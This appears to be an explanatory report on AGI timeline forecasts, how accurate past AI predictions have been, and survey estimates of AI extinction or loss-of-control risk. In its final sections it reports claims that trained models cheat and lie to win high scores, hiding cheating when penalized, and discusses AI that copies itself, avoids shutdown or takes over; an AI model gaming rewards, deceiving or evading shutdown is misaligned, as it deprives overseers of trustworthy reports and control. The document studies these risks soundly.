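Ruthenis's view is close to the last row. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that September, Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that language models would scale to a transformative technology. The main evidence is a type of mistake that has persisted through many generations of models. A model given a slightly altered version of a well-known riddle may answer the familiar version instead. A person can solve such a riddle in a minute or two, so time horizons of several hours would suggest that models rarely fail it.

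The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks that language models will always lack some important abilities. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regrets the word "plateau" and compares language models to the chess program Stockfish. Each version easily beats the last, but none will ever take over the world. On this view, language models may be improving only at the things they can learn, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't show that AGI is close.

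Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects people to build the first AGI by combining several significant ideas about intelligence. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls this the "conceptual AGI" view. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a discussion with Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen argues only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely. Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever have also argued that current methods lack something important.

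Someone who thinks AGI requires a missing idea can still expect it soon. Ruthenis finds ten years "implausibly long" for the discovery of a better approach. If that means a 90% chance of discovery within ten years at a constant rate, the rate is 23% a year, and the chance within three years is 50%. But Ruthenis offers the ten-year figure as little more than a feeling, and thinks an approach that required major changes would take at least five years.

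The missing approach might also need far less computing power than language models do, a possibility Byrnes discusses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). If so, a slowdown in chip production would do little to delay the breakthrough, and a constant rate would describe its chance of happening better than one that falls after 2029. One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable approach. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential, but notes that some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, came much later than they could have.

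Others think steady engineering will be enough. 80,000 Hours argues that much of AI's progress has come from applying far more computing power to the same techniques, and that confident claims about what models can never learn have often been wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could often say what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 could do so easily. METR has also found that AI does worse on the messier tasks in its tests but is improving on them at a similar rate to the other tasks.

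In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander considers how fundamental a breakthrough AGI would require. It might have to be as fundamental as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, or only comparable to the reasoning methods of 2024. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the human brain is one. If the missing idea is comparable to the reasoning methods, developers could probably build it into existing models within a year or two, so even a forecaster who is sure that something is missing might expect only a short delay.

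Evidence from 2026 somewhat favors the engineering view. AI's unexpected results in mathematics make it harder to argue that language models can't produce anything new, though Ruthenis had allowed that they might automate formal mathematics without becoming AGI. Nobody has shown that the same methods will work for long projects with vague goals, where a program can't check the answer. This evidence doesn't justify putting the chance that current methods suffice above 90% or below 10%.

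### Counting breakthroughs twice

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AI would probably need a large, trend-breaking breakthrough to automate all of AI research before 2028. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project could get a 2027 date for AI that outperforms the best human researchers just by extending recent progress in a straight line. If progress speeds up, an outcome that would have required a breakthrough may no longer need one.

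Reasoning training raises the same problem. Earlier attempts had failed because models made too many mistakes in long chains of steps, and few forecasters expected the method to start working so well in 2024. The best ECI score then began rising by about 15 points a year, up from about 8. A forecast that extends the trend of the past two years already includes this breakthrough, while one that extended the 2023 trend did not.

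According to 80,000 Hours, when one driver of AI progress weakens, researchers look for another, and so far they have found one each time. A long trend therefore includes the effects of several breakthroughs, and extending it means assuming that more will come.

Suppose AGI requires another 30 points on the ECI. That would take two years at 15 points a year and almost four at 8. Keeping up the faster pace may require another advance about as large as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now uses most of the computation in training, so companies can no longer expand it as fast as they did at first, and its gains may shrink as a result.

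A forecaster who extends the faster trend should therefore add only the chance of breakthroughs larger than reasoning training. If 5 of the 8 percentage points in the higher breakthrough rate are for ideas of that size or smaller, the forecaster should add a rate of 3%, which makes the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 27% instead of 37%. A forecaster who extends the slower trend can add the full 8%, but should then start with a chance below 20% from continued trends.

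## Whose forecasts have been accurate so far?

Most of the AI forecasts that can be checked so far were too cautious. It is too early to score a forecast of AGI in 2030, but the people who make such forecasts have also predicted test scores, revenue and mathematical proofs, and the results of many of those predictions are known. Todd compared the main groups in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His ranking is based on a small number of questions and doesn't hold on all of them.

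### Test scores and revenue

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could grade his own forecasts too. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. His forecasts were higher than most people's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

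Todd says part of his error came from thinking in percentage points. While scores are low, steady improvement tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess too low.

The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon were also too cautious. In April 2026, when the best horizon was 1.5 hours, Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked how long it would be at the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

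The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. That rate matches METR's original estimate of the trend since 2019. The horizon would reach almost six hours by the end of the year at the faster pace METR measured for models since 2023, and Todd forecast six hours. The panelists apparently gave the recent trend little weight. Superforecasters did slightly better than experts on this question, contrary to Todd's overall ranking.

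Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, written to describe an unusually fast path, put the largest company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. But Todd's guess of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

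### The AI Digest survey for 2025

One group did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict where AI would be at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI scored their answers:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
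|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

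The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of the survey's timing. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median year-end forecast of people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

The revenue forecast was half the true figure. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple. Tripling the companies' actual starting revenue of about $6.4 billion would have given about $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

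The respondents also underestimated one risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that AI would struggle to devise new threats, and they also didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough for the higher rating.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and finds that the researchers had been about right overall by the end of 2022. In an older analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every forecast by a fixed amount on the assumption that people always expect too little progress.

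### Mathematics

Forecasters missed by the widest margin in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a comparable problem in about 2054.

Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they sometimes can. Metz's *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. Large teams of AI agents searched for the proof while OpenAI's researchers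 carried key ideas from one team to another. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

The researchers also got the order of events wrong. In the same survey, they gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, twelve years before their date for the mathematics, but AI has now solved problems that no mathematician had solved, while it still can't do many ordinary jobs. The two dates didn't contradict each other, since a machine could outdo every mathematician and still fail at such a problem. But if researchers can't predict which abilities will come first, their dates for AI that has all of them deserve less trust.

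LEAP's experts came closer, but they were answering an easier question about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives the experts' figure for 2040 as 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so this question doesn't support Todd's ranking either.

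The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the 2030 question, the median expert's 20% scores 0.64. A quarter of the experts had given at least 50%, which scores 0.25 or lower, and another quarter had given 10% or less, which scores 0.81 or higher. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The stronger evidence is that forecasters missed in the same direction on FrontierMath, programming and revenue.

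Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That worry was reasonable but proved wrong. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading "AI 2027"

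The AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario, AI 2027. For each measurable prediction, it compared how fast reality moved with how fast the scenario moved. If the scenario takes six months to reach some level of revenue and reality takes nine, the pace is 67%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% and finds most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to 70–90%.

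The February figure depends on how the graders weight the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Coding benchmark scores were well behind the predictions. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

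The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which everything after 2026 in the scenario depends on. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that, since writing the scenario, the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the speedup started from a lower level but was growing at close to the rate the group expected. The scenario predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After METR's November report, the group judged this measure to be ahead of the scenario.

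In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 70% to 90% of the pace, without that allowance, it would begin between about March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, which neither the group nor its critics expect.

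The authors graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its outcome in a spreadsheet. By their account, the scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, while respondents in most surveys expected too little. Todd judges the scenario to be among the most accurate forecasts over these 18 months.

### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have made many dated forecasts. These are some of the clearest, with their status in early December 2026:

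| Who | When | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | Early 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Missed in general, roughly true inside Anthropic |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, though the wording is vague |
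| Altman | October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 is "plausible" | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | Due by January 2027 |
| Altman | August 2026 | A system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Due this month |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Open |
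| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Open |

Musk has the worst record. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's April 2024 forecast with his August 2026 forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be no later than 2027, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). By September he was allowing for 2028, Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. Musk expected a wait of 20 months in April 2024, and 29 months later he still expected to wait at least 15 more. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no answer.

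Amodei's forecasts have also been too early, but by less. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his Davos prediction for 2026 or 2027, which is still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks famous predictions, marks his prediction about code as missed. But Observer (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Claude Code said AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, so the prediction was roughly right for Anthropic, though not for other companies.

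Hassabis moved his AGI forecast later and then earlier again, much as outside forecasters did. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. By December 2025 he was saying five to ten years, then about 2030 in May 2026 and two to three years in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The October estimate was close to his original one. His definition of AGI is also strict. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him in January 2026 as requiring every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill.

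Legg has been steadier. In September he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He defines minimal AGI roughly as AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can. Digg reported in November that he now put the chance before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%. Unlike most of the others, Legg states a probability, so his forecast can be scored properly when the date comes.

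### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

AI company leaders see models months before the public does, and this has sometimes helped their forecasts. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) recounts Altman's August interview with TIME, in which he said he expected OpenAI's coming Astra models to be its first to invent new things in a way that mattered. TIME watched 16 agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem. Within about two weeks, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. An outsider who had seen only the public models had much less reason to expect it.

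AI company leaders profit from optimism. Marcus argues that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Altman's claim about AGI by the end of 2026 depends on his own view of what counts as AGI. OpenAI's research chief estimates that the company is 80% of the way to AGI, but the estimate isn't based on any agreed scale. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to get governments and economists to pay attention.

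Bias can arise without any sales motive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, the leaders of those companies would be a skewed sample even though they believe what they say. Companies can also have reasons to understate progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described AI's help with research more modestly than the private version did.

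OpenAI's automated research intern is a real achievement, but it is better evidence that the company can carry out a one-year plan than that its chief executive, Sam Altman, can foresee AGI. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) traces the goal to a livestream in October 2025. OpenAI set the target, directed its own staff and chips toward it, and announced that it had succeeded. It also wrote the definition of the intern, which is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published data showing that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, though they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

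Todd suggests correcting for leaders' optimism by expecting something they say is six months away to take six to 18 months. It is unclear whether longer forecasts should also be extended by up to a year or by up to three times their length. Amodei's January 2025 prediction had a latest date of the end of 2027, 35 months away. Adding a year would move that date to the end of 2028, while tripling the 35 months would move it to October 2033. The record so far consists mostly of short-range claims, so it can't show which method is right.

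A simple count of hits and misses is less useful, because anyone can raise their hit rate by predicting safer things, and without probabilities there is no way to correct for that. Of the five predictions AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, which are more likely to fail. State of AI Report, an annual industry review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69.

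### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2029 and the other gives 10%, so the reader averages them to 25%. Then AI passes a benchmark, which the first forecaster had considered twice as likely as the second had. The reader should now give the first forecaster two-thirds of the weight, which raises the chance of AGI to 30%. Four independent results of this kind in total would raise it to 38%.

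The results of 2025 and 2026 weren't independent. Reasoning training improved AI at mathematics, programming and long software tasks at once, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been wrong about all three. The number of separate tests is therefore closer to two or three than to the number of benchmarks. Longer-range predictions provide little evidence so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one wrong (that open models would fade) and four that can't be judged yet.

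Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. In the AI Digest survey, people who predicted benchmark scores about equally well expected HLMI at very different times.

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is already doing useful work, because customers pay for results rather than benchmark scores. Kokotajlo and Lifland give it much weight for this reason. Second Thoughts accepts that revenue is extraordinarily high for a young technology, but argues that it is low for systems as capable as the benchmarks imply. On that view, something the benchmarks don't measure still limits AI.

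Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Marcus cites new San Francisco Federal Reserve estimates of weak productivity growth. AI may already have affected some groups. Observer points to unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, but AI is only one possible cause.

This success is weaker evidence for late AGI dates than it may seem. *AI 2027* also forecast a fairly normal economy up to this point, with AI transforming AI research first and disrupting the job market only toward the end of 2026. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change will make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland expects evidence that distinguishes the two views to appear earlier, though it will need careful interpretation.

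## How likely do forecasters think loss of control is, and does the date matter?

Published estimates of the chance that AI leads to extinction or loss of control run from zero to 99.9%, partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because they are answering different questions. In the largest surveys, the median AI researcher's estimate is 5% or 10%, usually with no deadline. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, now puts the chance of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Expecting AGI sooner should raise such estimates only if earlier arrival is more dangerous or the question has a deadline.

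### Four questions for AI researchers

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways in its 2023 survey. A general question told everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most people also got one of three direct questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report the answers:

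| Outcome | Time limit | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely bad, for example through human extinction | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

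None of these is purely an estimate of loss of control, though the question about inability to control AI comes closest. For example, terrorists could cause extinction with a virus they designed with AI's help, even if every AI system stayed under human control.

Respondents gave slightly higher answers to the question about losing control than to the one about AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment. People often find a specific story easier to believe than the broader claim that includes it. But the difference in answers is smaller than the difference in medians. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%. Chance alone could explain the four-point difference between 47% and 51%.

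For the same reason, the small increase in researchers' worry since 2023 looks larger than it is. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the question about AI advances doubled to 10% in the December 2024 survey, but the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% a year earlier.

The 100-year limit made little difference either, lowering the 2023 mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the lower figure. Researchers apparently place nearly all of the risk within a century, which fits their 2047 forecast for HLMI.

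Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The survey results partly support this. The mean was 16.2% when the question asked about extinction directly, but 9% for the worst of five outcomes in the general question, which mentions extinction only as an example of that outcome, even though the general question assumes that HLMI will exist. The median was 5% for both questions, so the framing seems to have affected mainly the people who gave high numbers. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still think the public debate is confused. In the same survey, 55% of respondents to a question about public concerns said that concerns about AI risk come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

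The choice of respondents matters more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event began, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend a discussion of extinction are self-selected, but they also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had progressed a great deal.

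### Why superforecasters and specialists stayed apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 asked only about extinction, with a deadline of 2100. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing it, the median AI expert 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk generally 4.75%. After months of exchanging arguments, the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

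In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, covers 22 participants. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a takeover that left billions of people alive would not have counted. Neither group moved far toward the other. The journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents the project as a study of the method's limits.

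The participants had read and discussed each other's arguments for weeks, so they probably didn't disagree because they were unaware of the other side's case. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The sceptics started at 0.12%, so even a tenfold increase would have brought them only to 1.2%.

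Most of the disagreement concerned the decades after 2030. The groups differed on how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Moderate differences on each point produce a huge difference when multiplied together. If extinction requires things to go badly on all four, someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 20% overall, while someone who gives each step 19% gets 0.13%.

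The gap nearly closed when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included milder disasters, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlights the longer period, but the question also covered more outcomes, so it's impossible to tell how much each change mattered.

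The disagreement about speed has probably narrowed since, because superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. If the sceptics of 2023 have revised their dates similarly, their estimates of extinction by 2100 should have risen too, though perhaps only from 0.1% to a few tenths of a percent.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The panelists answered for LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, in which AI by 2030 is either still an assistant or at least as good as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's answers:

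| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers come closer than any others in the surveys to measuring how the date of AGI affects the risk. Some of the difference arises because very capable AI has more years to cause a disaster in the rapid scenario. That matters less by 2100, because the panel's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before then. If slow progress until 2030 lowers that to 70%, a 2% chance of catastrophe means about a 3% chance if AGI arrives, compared with 10% in the rapid scenario. The experts therefore seem to think early AGI is about three times as dangerous as late AGI.

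The panelists' main reason was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters think smaller disasters are likely, giving a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

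### What individual researchers say

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates by well-known people, from Yann LeCun's under 0.01% to Eliezer Yudkowsky's over 95% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% and Dario Amodei 10–25%. But the list mixes estimates of extinction, permanent disempowerment and other existential catastrophes, and gives no deadlines. Paul Christiano's 46%, for example, comes from a 2023 blog post, where it was the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

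More people gave numbers in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his former colleague Evan Hubinger. The nonprofit Palisade Research also released interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) has an estimate from August, before the resignation. The last two rows come from November interviews, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) and Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*.

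| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction from AI | None given | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% | SMARTmania |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Some form of AI takeover | 2040 | 35–40% | Dwarkesh Podcast |
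| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Prakash Narayanan, podcast host and former investor | "Doom" | 2050 | 0% | Shapira |

Summaries of a forecast can easily get its deadline wrong. The Los Angeles Times quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary at the top of the article says "this decade", which would leave a little over three years instead of ten. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and the same chance by the end of 2029 is about 3% a year.

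Palisade's interviewees are not a representative sample. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and its staff acknowledge that safety researchers are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Safety researchers know the arguments well, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

Narayanan's estimate of zero depends partly on what he counts as doom. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but argues that somebody has to pay for every data center and that competition will keep any single AI from taking control of the future. He also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, which many people would call extinction. Competition is a reason to doubt a takeover by one AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt gradual disempowerment, which competition drives.

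### Combining a date with a risk

A forecaster can combine a timeline with estimates of risk by dividing the future into periods and adding up the risk from each:

P(loss) = sum over periods of P(AGI arrives then) × P(loss given arrival then)

Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive eventually, and puts the risk of losing control at 50% if it arrives by the end of 2027 and 25% if it arrives later.

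| Chance of AGI by end of 2027 | Risk from early arrival | Risk from later arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 50% = 20% | 0.60 × 25% = 15% | 35% |
| 15% | 0.15 × 50% = 7.5% | 0.85 × 25% = 21.25% | About 29% |

Raising the chance of early arrival by 25 percentage points adds only about 6 points to the total risk, because late AGI is also dangerous. If the risk were 25% whenever AGI arrived, the date would make no difference. If the risk were 10% for early arrival and 3% for late arrival, roughly what the LEAP answers imply, the total would rise from about 4% to 6%.

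The date matters much more when the question has a deadline. Suppose that humans lose control within two years of AGI or not at all, and that AGI won't arrive in 2028 or 2029 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. The chance of losing control by the end of 2029 is then 20% with the early timeline and 7.5% with the late one. A forecaster who switches from the late timeline to the early one would nearly triple her estimate for the next three years, while her estimate with no deadline would rise by only a fifth.

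Loss of control might also come long after AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates how long after AGI humans would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, by his estimates there would be a 25% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2030. Disaster would still require an AI that wanted to eliminate people.

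### Is early arrival riskier?

The most common reason to think so is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). If a company used a misaligned SAR to build its successors, each new generation could also be misaligned. If such AI arrived later, researchers would have more time to find a solution.

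Weak security is another reason. If a company stops work because its newest model is dangerous, and another country then steals that model, the company faces an equally advanced rival that may take fewer precautions, and it will find it hard to keep its work paused. Christiano therefore wants the leading companies to pause improvements in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also predicts, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to check other AI.

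Some of this danger comes from the speed of progress, not from the date. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will probably be because AI has been improving AI very quickly, which would leave people little time to react whatever the year. A forecaster can therefore reasonably give a higher risk for early arrival, but that doesn't mean deliberately delaying AGI would cut the risk from 50% to 25%. If chips kept accumulating during a pause, progress afterward might be faster. A pause would lower the risk only if people used the time to improve alignment, security or regulation.

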